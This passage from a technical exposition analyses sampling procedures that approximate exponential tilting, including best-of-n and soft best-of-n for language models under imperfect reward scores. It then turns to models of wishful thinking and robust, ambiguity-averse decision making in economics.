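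The number of options doesn't by itself affect the average number of draws. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. With β = 10, the formula gives an average of about 19 draws, and it would give nearly the same for a thousand such options. Splitting an option into copies and dividing its base probability among the copies doesn't change the average either.

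For this kind of search, the KL divergence, which the opening section used as the penalty for deliberation, is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average number of draws. That average equals t(best)/q(best), the largest factor by which tilting raises any option's probability. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of each option's factor over the options actually chosen, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest factor. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.574, while the average number of draws is 2.53, whose logarithm is 0.929.

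### When the maximum is unknown

Rejection sampling avoids computing Z but still requires the highest utility, U*. A decision maker who doesn't know U* must guess a target. If the guess is too high, the accepted options still follow the tilted rule, because the common factor cancels as before, but the search takes exp(β × the excess) times as many draws on average. Raising the target from 3 to 5 increases the average from 2.53 draws to 18.7.

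If the guess is too low, the search is quicker but the rule changes. An acceptance probability cannot exceed 1, so the decision maker accepts all options at or above the target and treats them alike. With a target of 1, the options worth 3 and 1 are each chosen with probability 0.422, the worthless one is chosen with probability 0.155, and the search takes 1.27 draws on average. This is the tilted rule for someone who sees no value in exceeding the target. It is arguably closer than the exact version to what Simon meant by satisficing.

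If the scores have a known upper limit, that limit is a safe target, but using it can require many draws. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a language model that proposes responses to a prompt and a second model that scores them. They point out that sampling from the tilted rule this way can take a number of draws exponential in β times the range of the scores.

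Metropolis sampling, which physicists introduced in 1953, needs no target at all. The decision maker holds one option at a time, starting with a draw from the base. They then draw a rival. If the rival is at least as good, they switch to it, and if it is worse by d, they switch with probability exp(−βd). After many rounds, the option in hand follows the tilted rule. To see why, suppose that it already does. The probability of holding a and switching to b is then

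t(a) q(b) min(1, exp(β(U(b) − U(a)))) = q(a) q(b) min(exp(βU(a)), exp(βU(b))) / Z.

The right-hand side is symmetric in a and b, so switches from a to b are exactly as common as switches from b to a, and the distribution does not change. The procedure compares just two options at a time, but it reaches the tilted rule only in the limit.

### Stopping early

A decision maker with a deadline may have to stop before either procedure finishes. In their version of rejection sampling, Huang and colleagues cap the number of tries at N and, if all of them fail, return one more draw without testing it. The result is a mixture of the tilted rule, with weight 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the base distribution, with weight (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a draw is accepted.

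With a cap of three in the running example, the probabilities are 0.731, 0.163 and 0.107. Metropolis sampling with three rivals gives 0.731, 0.195 and 0.074. The two procedures agree on the best option because in both, each extra draw closes 39.5 per cent of the gap between its current probability and 0.844. A decision maker whose fallback is the last option they rejected, instead of a fresh draw, gets the best option with probability only 0.657, because they never reject the best option and so never fall back on it.

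Stopping early has a different effect from lowering β. Under a softmax rule, the log-odds for a utility gap of 2 are twice those for a gap of 1. With rejection sampling capped at three tries, the log-odds are 1.50 for a gap of 2 and 0.42 for a gap of 1. Gottwald and Braun describe a process that would handle interruption better. As β rises from zero, the tilted distributions trace a path away from the base distribution, and a decision maker who moved along that path could stop anywhere and still have made the best trade-off for the resources spent so far. The two samplers above target a single β from the start and do not follow this path.

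### Keeping the best of n draws

The simplest procedure with a fixed budget is best-of-n, which draws n options from the base and keeps the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that people who build on language models use it often because it needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

Its distribution follows from one observation. The best of n draws is no better than option a exactly when all n draws are no better than a. Let F(a) be the base probability of drawing something no better than a, and F⁻(a) the base probability of drawing something strictly worse. If no two options tie, then

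probability of choosing a = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n.

For the options worth 3, 1 and 0 and n = 3, the choice probabilities are 1 − 8/27 = 19/27 ≈ 0.704 for the best, 8/27 − 1/27 = 7/27 ≈ 0.259 for the middle one and 1/27 ≈ 0.037 for the worst.

This formula depends only on how the options rank. If the best option were worth 300 instead of 3, the tilted rule at β = 1 would choose it almost every time, but best-of-3 would still miss it in 8 cases out of 27. Best-of-n can raise an option's probability by at most a factor of n, however good the option is.

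A fair comparison sets β so that both rules have the same KL divergence from the uniform base. For best-of-3 this divergence is 0.379, which tilting matches at β = 0.744. The tilted probabilities are then 0.750, 0.169 and 0.080, and the expected utility is 2.419, against 2.370 for best-of-3. The tilted rule's expected utility has to be higher, because tilting maximises expected utility for a given divergence, but the margin is small.

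For larger problems, researchers often use a formula for the divergence of best-of-n from the base:

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n is exact when scores are continuous. Each draw then has a rank u, uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers stated that this equality holds in general, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. For best-of-3 in the example, it gives 0.432, while the true divergence is 0.379.

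The error can be much larger. With two equally likely options, the better one is chosen with probability 1 − 1/2^n. The divergence therefore cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.693, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is inaccurate when the same option is likely to come up more than once among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no option has a base probability above δ. For long texts, where any exact wording is very unlikely, the formula is usually accurate.

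### When best-of-n approximates tilting

Best-of-n and tilting both multiply base probabilities by a factor that increases with the score. For continuous scores, best-of-n multiplies the density by n F(U)^(n−1), and tilting multiplies it by exp(βU)/Z. The two agree everywhere only if (n − 1) log F(U) equals βU plus a constant, which requires the shortfall from the top score to be exponentially distributed with mean (n − 1)/β. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case of exact agreement when all scores are distinct. For example, if the shortfall is exponential with mean 1, best-of-3 is the same rule as tilting with β = 2.

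For other score distributions, the two rules agree approximately. Suppose scores under the base are normal with standard deviation 1. Tilting with parameter β raises the average score by β and has a divergence of β²/2, so a divergence of K allows a gain of √(2K). The expected maximum of n draws is at most √(2 log n), and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum approaches this bound as n grows. At n = 1,000, the expected maximum is 3.24, while tilting with the same divergence as picking the best draw gains 3.44. Returns diminish quickly under either rule, and going from a thousand draws to a million raises the bound by only 41 per cent.

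*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit theorem for long sequences. It assumes that a model produces m tokens (words or pieces of words) independently and that the score adds up over tokens. If the number of samples n grows as exp(mδ), where δ is the allowed divergence per token, best-of-n and the tilted rule become equivalent as m increases. But real language models do not produce tokens independently, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

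Both theorems explain why best-of-n does so well against more elaborate methods, but the procedure they describe is impractical for long texts. With δ = 0.1, a text of 100 tokens already requires about 22,000 draws, and one of 1,000 tokens requires e^100. The 2026 theorem also concerns the divergence per token, which can go to zero while the divergence between whole texts does not.

### Soft best-of-n

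The decision maker can pick among the n draws with softmax probabilities at the desired β instead of always keeping the best one. This is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the n scores and keeping the draw with the highest total. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method as soft best-of-n. With n = 1, it samples from the base distribution. As n grows, the draws come to resemble the base distribution, so a softmax choice among them approaches the tilted rule for any scores. When β is infinite, the method is ordinary best-of-n.

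The table compares the procedures on the options worth 3, 1 and 0, with a uniform base.

| Procedure | Draws | Worth 3 | Worth 1 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilting, β = 1 | 2.53 on average | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Rejection sampling, three tries, then a spare draw | up to 4 | 0.731 | 0.163 | 0.107 |
| Metropolis sampling, three rivals | 4 | 0.731 | 0.195 | 0.074 |
| Best-of-3 | 3 | 0.704 | 0.259 | 0.037 |
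| Soft best-of-3, β = 1 | 3 | 0.626 | 0.251 | 0.123 |

With only three draws, soft best-of-n is further from the tilted rule than plain best-of-n, because it adds randomness to a sample that may already lack the best option. With more draws, soft best-of-n is closer. Plain best-of-10 selects the best option 98 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent under the tilted rule, and the gap grows as n rises.

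Verdun and colleagues prove that the divergence of the tilted rule from soft best-of-n is at most log(1 + c²/n), where c is the standard deviation of exp(βU) under the base divided by its mean. In the example c² is 1.18, so a hundred draws bring the divergence below 0.012. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they show that no better rate is possible in general. A high β makes c large, however, and more draws are then needed. The tilted rule nearly always picks the best option when β is high, and a sampler cannot match it without a fair chance of drawing that option. For scores between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after 369 draws at β = 5 and about 55,000 at β = 10.

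### When the score is wrong

So far the decision maker has known the true utility of every draw. Often they have only an estimate of it, such as the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. With more draws, they then find better options, but also more options that the score overrates.

Suppose we change the example so that the options worth 3, 1 and 0 each have a base probability of 0.33, and a fourth option, with probability 0.01, is worth nothing but gets the highest score. Best-of-n picks the fourth option with probability 1 − 0.99^n. The average true utility is 1.32 with one draw, peaks at 2.70 with eight, and falls to 1.10 with a hundred. The tilted rule also picks the fourth option more often as β rises. If that option's score is 4 and the other scores are correct, the probability is 6 per cent at β = 1 and 82 per cent at β = 5.

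Huang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when the score is accurate on average under the base. Their bound on the loss from best-of-n has one part that falls roughly as 1/n, because more draws include better responses, and another that grows as √n times the typical error of the score. They also construct cases in which the loss does grow at that second rate. In their tests, the language model Phi-3-Mini produced up to 8,192 responses per school mathematics problem. Accuracy was 5.6 per cent lower than for a single draw when the weakest of four reward models chose the response, and 13.1 per cent higher when the largest did.

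Their remedy replaces the exponential with a gentler function. It multiplies an option's base probability by β(U − c), or by zero if that is negative, where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. This rule comes from penalising the χ² divergence instead of KL, which puts a heavier penalty on large increases in probability. In the same two tests it gained 0.9 and 12.4 per cent. It fixed the exponential rule's poor result under the bad score and gave up little, if anything, under the good one. It also needs fewer draws, since the number grows in proportion to β and not exponentially.

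*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends best-of-n by changing the measure of success. It counts how often the chosen response beats a fresh draw from the base, and it measures the score's error by how often the score ranks a pair of responses wrongly. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. This result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result. Best-of-n uses only rankings, so it looks better under a criterion that ignores how much better one response is than another. Where a rare response could be extremely good or bad, expected utility seems the more relevant measure, and Huang and colleagues' criticism still applies.

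Even by the gentler standard, too many draws do harm. Sriraman and Block's fix is to draw many options and pick at random from the top fraction 1/M, so that no option's probability can rise by more than a factor of M. In the example with the impostor, picking from the top third of a very large sample selects the impostor 3 per cent of the time and yields an average of 2.91, better than best-of-n at its peak. Extra draws no longer do harm, though someone still has to choose M.

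Soft best-of-n offers a different kind of partial protection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that the softer choice reduces the damage from a flawed score, especially when the score is poor. The drawback is that it sometimes passes over better draws when the score is accurate.

The improvement a score can support depends on the data used to learn it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model a score learned from M pairwise comparisons, with normally distributed true utilities. They show that the gain over the base is at most proportional to the square root of either the allowed divergence K or log M, whichever is smaller. Allowing more divergence than about log M therefore does not raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the score's errors. They then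 trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a much larger model. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M for both exponential tilting and best-of-n. For the smallest reward model, though, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

### A few mental samples

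People may also decide by sampling. In many experiments they seem to choose as if they had consulted only one or a few random draws from their beliefs. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argued in *One and Done?* that this can be the best policy when drawing samples takes time, even though it seems to make poor use of what people know.

A simple calculation shows the force of the argument. Someone must pick one of two answers, and the first is right with probability p. Over many such decisions, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common. The person cannot read off p, but can draw mental samples, each of which favours the first answer with probability p, and go with the majority. If j of k samples favour the first answer, it is right with probability (j + 1)/(k + 2), and all values of j are equally common. For odd k, the average accuracy is therefore

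3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)).

One sample gives 0.667, three give 0.700 and five give 0.714. Knowing p exactly would give 0.750, so one sample achieves 89 per cent of the maximum.

Now suppose the person wants as many right answers per hour as possible. Each decision takes the time for k samples plus a fixed time for everything else, such as reading the question and responding. One sample is best if the fixed time is less than 39 times as long as a sample takes, and three are best if it is between 39 and 95 times as long. If a sample takes a tenth of a second, one is best when the rest of the decision takes less than 3.9 seconds.

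The argument assumes that the time saved goes into further decisions of the same kind, and that every mistake is equally bad. Neither assumption holds for someone choosing a house. The argument also gives only an average number of samples, but a sensible person might take more for hard questions. *Think Again?* (Hamrick, Smith and colleagues, 2015) tested that possibility by asking people whether a bouncing ball would go through a hole. A model that keeps simulating until the evidence is strong enough predicted both their answers and their response times, including longer times when the outcome was more uncertain.

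Choosing from a few samples can be equivalent to following a softmax rule. A person who draws one sample gives each answer with the probability that it is right, which is softmax with log probability as the utility and β = 1. If the person draws k samples and starts again unless all of them agree, the result is softmax with β = k. Majority voting over several samples is not equivalent to softmax with any fixed β. When the likelier of two answers has probability 0.7, a person drawing three samples chooses it with probability 0.784 under majority voting and 0.927 under the unanimity rule.

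The difference is clearer when payoffs vary. Suppose the sure option is worth 1 and the risky option pays 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. A person who imagines one outcome of the risky option and compares it with 1 takes the risk 30 per cent of the time. With two imagined outcomes, this rises to 51 per cent, because one success is enough to bring the average above 1. With three it is 44 per cent, if ties are broken evenly, and with ten it is 35 per cent. A softmax rule with a uniform base, applied to the expected payoffs of 1 and 0.9, never picks the worse option more than half the time, and picks it less often as β rises.

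If the prize goes up from 3 to 30, the one-sample chooser still takes the risk 30 per cent of the time, while the softmax rule with β = 1 almost always takes it. The one-sample chooser ignores the size of the prize, which is a serious defect in a decision procedure. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Overrepresentation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, proposed that people who can draw only a few samples imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur, and partly correct for this by giving each one less weight. Their choices would then respond to large prizes and large losses, but they would overestimate how likely such outcomes are.

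## What happens to beliefs when utility depends on an unknown state?

In the earlier example, the sure option is worth 1, and the risky one pays 3 in the good state (probability 0.3) and 0 in the bad one. With β = 1 and equal base probabilities, the option the decision maker is more likely to choose depends on whether we average over states before or after taking the exponential.

Averaging the payoffs first, as Pitis does for matters of chance, makes the risky option worth 0.9, and the decision maker takes the risk with probability 0.475. This is the softmax of expected utility. Averaging the exponentials first gives

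0.3 exp(3) + 0.7 exp(0) = 6.726,

and the logarithm of this is 1.906. The risky option now looks almost twice as good as the sure one, and the decision maker takes it with probability 6.726 / (6.726 + 2.718), or 0.712.

The exponential function is convex, so an average of exponentials is never below the exponential of the average. For positive β, averaging the exponentials therefore always raises the value of an option with an uncertain payoff and leaves the value of a sure one unchanged. The risky payoff has a variance of 1.89, so for small β its value rises by about 0.945β.

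### Who controls the state?

Both calculations maximise expected utility minus a KL penalty, but they differ in which probabilities the decision maker can change. Each of the four combinations of an option and a state has a base probability equal to the option's base probability times the state's prior. The softmax of expected utility is optimal if the decision maker can change only the probabilities of the options, while averaging the exponentials is optimal if they can change the probability of any combination, and therefore the probabilities of the states too.

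| | Base | Tilting options only | Tilting options and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option, good state | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.638 |
| Risky option, bad state | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.074 |
| Sure option, good state | 0.150 | 0.157 | 0.086 |
| Sure option, bad state | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.201 |
| Good state, overall | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.724 |

The last column shows what the rule from the opening section gives when "take the risk and win" is treated as an item on the menu. That makes sense for someone who can influence the state and incurs a penalty for doing so at the assumed rate. Their choice is worth 1.552, compared with 0.951 for someone who controls only the option. But if the state is a matter of chance, the extra 0.601 is unattainable. Someone who takes the risk 71.2 per cent of the time then gets 0.929 on average, less than they would get by always choosing the sure option.

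A decision maker can do joint tilting by accident. Suppose they use rejection sampling and accept an option with probability exp(payoff − 3), where the payoff is that of a single imagined outcome rather than the option's average. They are then sampling pairs of options and states, so they choose the risky option 71.2 per cent of the time. In 89.6 per cent of those cases, the outcome they imagined when they accepted was a win. To get the softmax of expected utility, they would have to average over outcomes before deciding whether to accept.

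### The tilted belief

The figure of 89.6 per cent is the probability of the good state given the risky option under the joint tilt. In general, if p(ω) is the prior probability of state ω and u(a, ω) is the payoff of action a in that state, the joint tilt gives the pair a probability proportional to q(a) p(ω) exp(βu(a, ω)). Once we fix the action, q(a) cancels, which leaves

p_a(ω) = p(ω) exp(βu(a, ω)) / Σ p(ω′) exp(βu(a, ω′)), summed over all states ω′.

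This is the tilted belief. For the risky option, it raises the probability of the good state from 0.3 to 6.026/6.726, or 0.896. For the sure option, the payoff is the same in both states, so the exponentials cancel and the belief stays at 0.3. With β = −1, the tilt favours the bad state, so the probability of the good state given the risky option falls to 0.021, and the option is worth −log(0.3 exp(−3) + 0.7), or 0.336.

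The formula looks like Bayes' rule with the exponential of the payoff in place of the likelihood of some evidence. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, interprets it to mean that a person's stake in an event affects their belief as if it were evidence about the event. In the example, wanting to win has the same effect as evidence that favours the good state by 20 to 1. A single parameter sets the weight of this pseudo-evidence, and its sign distinguishes optimists from pessimists. An earlier version of the paper, Mayraz (2008), derives the form of these beliefs from the assumption that adding a constant to every payoff does not change the distortion.

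Real evidence has a property that tilted beliefs lack. Someone who is about to learn something cannot expect, on average, to become more confident of the good state, since they could then raise their confidence straight away. The beliefs they might end up with, weighted by how likely they are to reach each one, must average back to the prior. The tilted beliefs instead average to

0.712 × 0.896 + 0.288 × 0.3 = 0.724.

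Bayesian updating from a prior of 0.3 could not produce these beliefs, because they do not average back to the prior. An observer who knew that the decision maker had no information about the state would still give the good state a probability of 0.3 after seeing the decision maker take the risk. The observer's belief is the revealed posterior, which does average back to 0.3.

The strength of the tilt on beliefs need not match the strength of the tilt on actions. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, give each its own parameter. If β governs actions and η governs beliefs, the decision maker first values each option at

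V_η(a) = (1/η) log Σ p(ω) exp(ηu(a, ω))

and then applies the tilting rule to these values with parameter β. The table keeps β at 1 and varies η.

| η | Belief in the good state, given the risky option | Value of the risky option | Probability of taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (limit) | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |
| −1 | 0.021 | 0.336 | 0.340 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 1.906 | 0.712 |
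| ∞ (limit) | 1 | 3 | 0.881 |

The softmax of expected utility is the row with η = 0, and the joint tilt is the row with η = β.

The result also depends on what counts as the state. Grau-Moya and colleagues tilt beliefs about how the world works, but take an ordinary average over chance outcomes. Suppose the prior of 0.3 comes from two equally credible forecasts, one giving the good state a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.1. The risky option has an expected payoff of 1.5 under the first forecast and 0.3 under the second. Tilting only the weights on the forecasts, with η = 1, makes the option worth log(0.5 exp(1.5) + 0.5 exp(0.3)), or 1.070, and raises the probability of the good state to just 0.407. Tilting the outcome probabilities directly makes the option worth 1.906. The right calculation depends on which facts the decision maker has doubts or wishes about.

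### Believing what pleases

Caplin and Leahy (2019) suggest in *Wishful Thinking* that people hold tilted beliefs because they enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. In their model, a person chooses an action together with a belief about the state, to maximise their anticipated payoff minus a penalty for self-deception. The penalty is 1/β times the KL divergence of the chosen belief from an objective observer's belief. This divergence measures how readily evidence would tell the two beliefs apart if the chosen one were true, so a flattering belief carries a small penalty when experience does not clearly contradict it.

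For a fixed action, this is the problem from the opening section with states in place of options, so the best belief is the tilted one. With β = 1, someone who takes the risk believes in the good state with probability 0.896 and expects a payoff of 2.688. Subtracting the self-deception penalty of 0.782 leaves 1.906. The sure option is worth 1 whatever they believe, so they always take the risk. In this model, β affects only beliefs, and the person always chooses the action with the highest value after the penalty.

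Much milder wishfulness would also lead to the risky choice. The wishful thinker prefers the risky option whenever β exceeds 0.102, and at that threshold their belief in the good state is 0.368. An objective person would take the risk if the probability were above one third. The wishful thinker's belief must be slightly higher because the pleasure of anticipation also has to offset the penalty for distorting the belief.

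The distortion is greatest when the state is uncertain and the payoff depends heavily on it. A state with zero prior probability stays at zero, and one that is nearly certain has little room to rise. When the payoffs of two states differ by d, the probability of the better state rises most if its prior is 1/(1 + exp(βd/2)). For the risky option, this prior is 0.18, and the tilt raises the probability of the good state to 0.82.

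Caplin and Leahy use the model to explain procrastination. A task costs 1 today. If the person puts it off, they are equally likely to be free tomorrow, when it will cost 0.5, or busy, in which case it will eventually cost 2. Delay costs 1.25 on average, so someone with objective beliefs acts now. With β = 1, a wishful thinker who delays believes they will be free with probability 0.82 and expects a cost of only 0.77. Caplin and Leahy compare this figure with 1 and conclude that the person delays. But the objective function in their model also includes a penalty for distorting beliefs, which raises the total cost of delay to 0.992. This is still just below 1, so the conclusion holds, but it would fail if β were slightly smaller.

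A person's belief about the state depends on the action they plan to take, so they can hold contradictory beliefs about the same fact under different plans. Caplin and Leahy show how this can lead to trade. In their example, one asset pays 6, 2, 2 and 2 across four equally likely states, and another pays 4, 4, 3 and 1. Both pay 3 on average, so an objective investor is indifferent. A wishful investor with β = 1 values the first asset at 4.67 and the second at 3.50, and holds the first. Suppose they then learn that one of the last two states has occurred. The first asset now pays 2 for certain, while the second pays 3 or 1, and the wishful investor can believe that 3 is more likely. They offer to swap, and the objective investor, who values both assets at 2, is willing to accept. The news causes a trade even though it lowers both assets' average payoffs by the same amount.

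This account assumes that people foresee how an action will change their beliefs. Someone who doesn't foresee this would compare 0.9 with 1 and choose the sure option. But if that person already owned the risky option, they would come to expect 2.688 from it and refuse to exchange it for the sure one. Caplin and Leahy offer this as an explanation of the endowment effect, the tendency of people to value things more once they own them.

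The most questionable part of the model is how it penalizes distorted beliefs. Believing in the good state leads the person to give up a payoff of 1 for one that averages 0.9, but their calculation omits this loss of 0.1. An earlier model by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker counts this kind of loss and has no separate penalty for distortion. To do so, it must assume that the person uses the true probabilities to choose beliefs once, at the start of life, and then forgets those probabilities. Caplin and Leahy's model avoids this split between a self who knows the true probabilities and a later self who doesn't, but it assumes a penalty whose form comes from statistics and not from evidence about self-deception.

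*Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2023) allows a broad family of divergences as penalties and finds that people still shift probability towards states with high payoffs. With a χ² penalty at a rate of 1, the value of an option is its mean payoff plus a quarter of the variance, provided that its worst payoff is not too far below the mean. The risky option is then worth 1.373, and the belief in the good state is 0.615. If the penalty rate falls below 0.45, the person gives the bad state a probability of exactly zero, which Burgh and Melo call cognitive censoring. A KL penalty never produces this, just as it never rules out an option. With some other penalties, people can give positive probability to a state that the prior rules out, but only if it is the best state.

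### Planning against a tilted worst case

A negative β describes a cautious person. Macroeconomists use this version for decision makers who have a model of the economy but do not fully trust it. As Hansen and Sargent explain in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, such a person wants a decision rule that works well across a set of models surrounding their own. Their criterion, known as multiplier preferences, gives an action the value

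min over p′ of { Σ p′(ω) u(a, ω) + λ KL(p′, p) }.

One can picture an adversary who chooses the probabilities p′ to minimize the decision maker's expected payoff plus a penalty of λ per nat of relative entropy from the prior p. A high λ means that the decision maker trusts the prior. The adversary's best choice is the tilted belief with β = −1/λ. For the risky option with λ = 1, this choice lowers the probability of the good state to 0.021 and the expected payoff to 0.063. Adding the penalty of 0.273 gives the option a value of 0.336, compared with 1 for the sure option.

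The cautious person's best guess for the probability of the good state is still 0.3. They guard against the tilted distribution, which puts it at 0.021, but need not believe it. The wishful thinker actually expects to win. Caplin and Leahy point out that the two models differ mathematically only in the sign of the parameter, and they consider each better suited to some situations, such as wishful thinking for entrepreneurs and caution for asset prices in normal times. Experiments give some support to both models, so the formula alone does not predict whether beliefs will tilt toward good or bad states.

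### Why choices alone cannot reveal the beliefs

Wishful thinkers behave exactly like people with accurate beliefs and a different utility function. The proof is short. By the variational identity, an action a with its best belief is worth (1/β) log Σ p(ω) exp(βu(a, ω)) to the wishful thinker, who chooses the action for which this is largest. For positive β, the function (1/β) log x increases with x, so the same action also has the largest value of

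Σ p(ω) exp(βu(a, ω)).

This is expected utility under the undistorted prior, with exp(βu) as the utility function. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* (Steiner, Robson and Samuelson, 2022) proves the equivalence this way and concludes that an analyst who does not know a person's utility function cannot tell from the person's choices which of the two models applies. The same argument with a minimum shows that the cautious person maximises the expected value of −exp(−u/λ).

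In the running example, an observer sees someone take the risk. The person may value the outcomes at 3, 1 and 0 and wishfully believe the probability is 0.896. Or they may accept the probability of 0.3 but value the outcomes at 20.09, 2.72 and 1, so that the risky option is worth 6.73 on average. Both explanations predict the same choices among all actions that depend on this state. Because the exponential is convex, the person with accurate beliefs must be less averse to risk than the wishful thinker's utilities would suggest, as *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) notes.

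The difficulty also arises outside exponential tilting. Rozen (2013) and two co-authors show that the choices of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser also fit a continuum of other accounts, in which optimistic or pessimistic beliefs depend on the possible outcomes of the action. Which explanation is right still matters, because better information about the odds might help someone who deceives themselves but would not help someone who already knows the odds and likes the gamble.

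An observer therefore needs another kind of data. Caplin and Leahy suggest asking people what they believe, since the wishful thinker would report a probability of 0.896 and the risk lover 0.3. This relies on people answering truthfully.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows how to use choices alone, provided that some of them involve known odds. The method builds on Ellsberg's example of two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions.

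Multiplier preferences can produce this pattern because the decision maker averages over known odds before taking the exponential, and over unknown states afterwards. Suppose that winning is worth 3 and losing is worth 0. A bet on the known urn is worth 1.5. For the unknown urn, someone who is indifferent between the colours has a prior of one half, and with λ = 1 the bet is worth −log(0.5 exp(−3) + 0.5), or 0.645. A wishful thinker with β = 1 who can deceive themselves only about the unknown urn would value that bet at 2.355 and prefer it to the bet on the known urn. We can infer a person's utilities from their choices among bets with known odds, and then infer λ from the sure amount they would accept in place of the bet on the unknown urn.

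Strzalecki also identifies the axiom that leads to the exponential form, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. It states that if two actions have the same consequences in some states, those shared consequences should not affect the ranking. The result starts from a broad class of cautious preferences in which an adversary incurs a penalty, not necessarily KL, for changing the probabilities. Adding the same utility k to every outcome doesn't affect how these preferences rank actions. Adding the sure-thing principle forces the person to rank actions by Σ p(ω) φ(u(a, ω)) for some increasing function φ. The two requirements are compatible only if, for every k, φ(x + k) is a positive multiple of φ(x) plus a constant. The only increasing, concave functions with this property are the straight line, which gives ordinary expected utility, and −exp(−x/λ), up to scale. The functional equation behind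 Luce's rule is similar, but involves multiplying odds instead of shifting all payoffs together.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) uses the same axiom to characterise a statistician who fears that each candidate model is slightly wrong. A further axiom is needed to make the penalty rate the same for every model, because the sure-thing principle does not require this.

### Two layers of doubt

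A person may distrust each of several forecasts and also distrust the weights they place on them. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, studies a decision maker who has a separate KL penalty for each doubt. Let π be a forecast, with weight μ(π). The decision maker first gives the action a cautious value under each forecast,

v(π) = −λ log Σ π(ω) exp(−u(ω)/λ), summed over states,

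and then combines these values cautiously,

V = −ξ log Σ μ(π) exp(−v(π)/ξ), summed over forecasts.

A low λ means strong doubt about the forecasts, and a low ξ means strong doubt about the weights. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

V = −ξ log Σ μ(π) [ Σ π(ω) exp(−u(ω)/λ) ]^(λ/ξ).

If λ and ξ are equal, the exponent is 1 and the two averages become one. V is then a single log-sum-exp whose prior is the weighted average of the forecasts, so only that average matters. In the running example, with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.1 for the good state and both penalties at 1, the risky option is worth 0.645 under the first forecast and 0.100 under the second. Combining these values gives 0.336, the same value as under a single forecast of 0.3.

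Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent noted in 2007 that equal penalties allow this simplification, and Hashidate proves that, in general, only equal penalties do. The KL divergence between two joint distributions of forecast and state equals the divergence between the weights on the forecasts plus the average divergence within each forecast. A single KL penalty on the joint distribution therefore gives both terms the same weight, so it cannot penalize the two doubts at different rates.

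When the penalties are unequal, no single rate reproduces all of the person's choices, as Hashidate's investor example shows. Two equally weighted forecasts agree that a normal year has a probability of 0.3. One gives a boom 0.5 and a crash 0.2, and the other reverses these figures. Let λ be 1 and ξ be 3. For a claim that pays 1 in a normal year, the forecasts agree, so only λ matters and the rate that reproduces the claim's value is 1. For a claim that pays 1 in a boom, about 10 per cent of the variance comes from disagreement between the forecasts, and the required rate is 1.062. Because the required rate varies between claims, an observer who knows which forecasts the person has in mind could in principle estimate λ and ξ separately.

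The simplification also removes a feature that many economists want in such a model. The table gives the value of the risky option when the forecasts disagree and when they agree. The forecasts average 0.3 in both cases.

| Penalty rates | Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.1 | Both forecasts 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, ξ = 1 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| λ = 1, ξ = 3 | 0.360 | 0.336 |
| λ = 3, ξ = 1 | 0.560 | 0.631 |

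When the rates are equal, disagreement between forecasts makes no difference, but it does matter to someone who is more worried about the weights than about the forecasts, as in the last row. Hashidate sees no reason to expect equal rates, because an investor's doubts about the market differ from their doubts about their own judgement of advisers. Economists who replace a two-layer model with a single log-sum-exp are therefore making a substantive assumption about attitudes, and they need a better justification than convenience.

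### A fixed action gives information no value

The log-sum-exp value of the risky option, 1.906, is not what the option is worth to someone who can learn about the state subject to a KL penalty. The formula for wishful thinking and economists' models of attention both subtract a KL penalty from an expected payoff, but Hashidate proves that the two values differ for any single fixed action unless its payoff is the same in every state.

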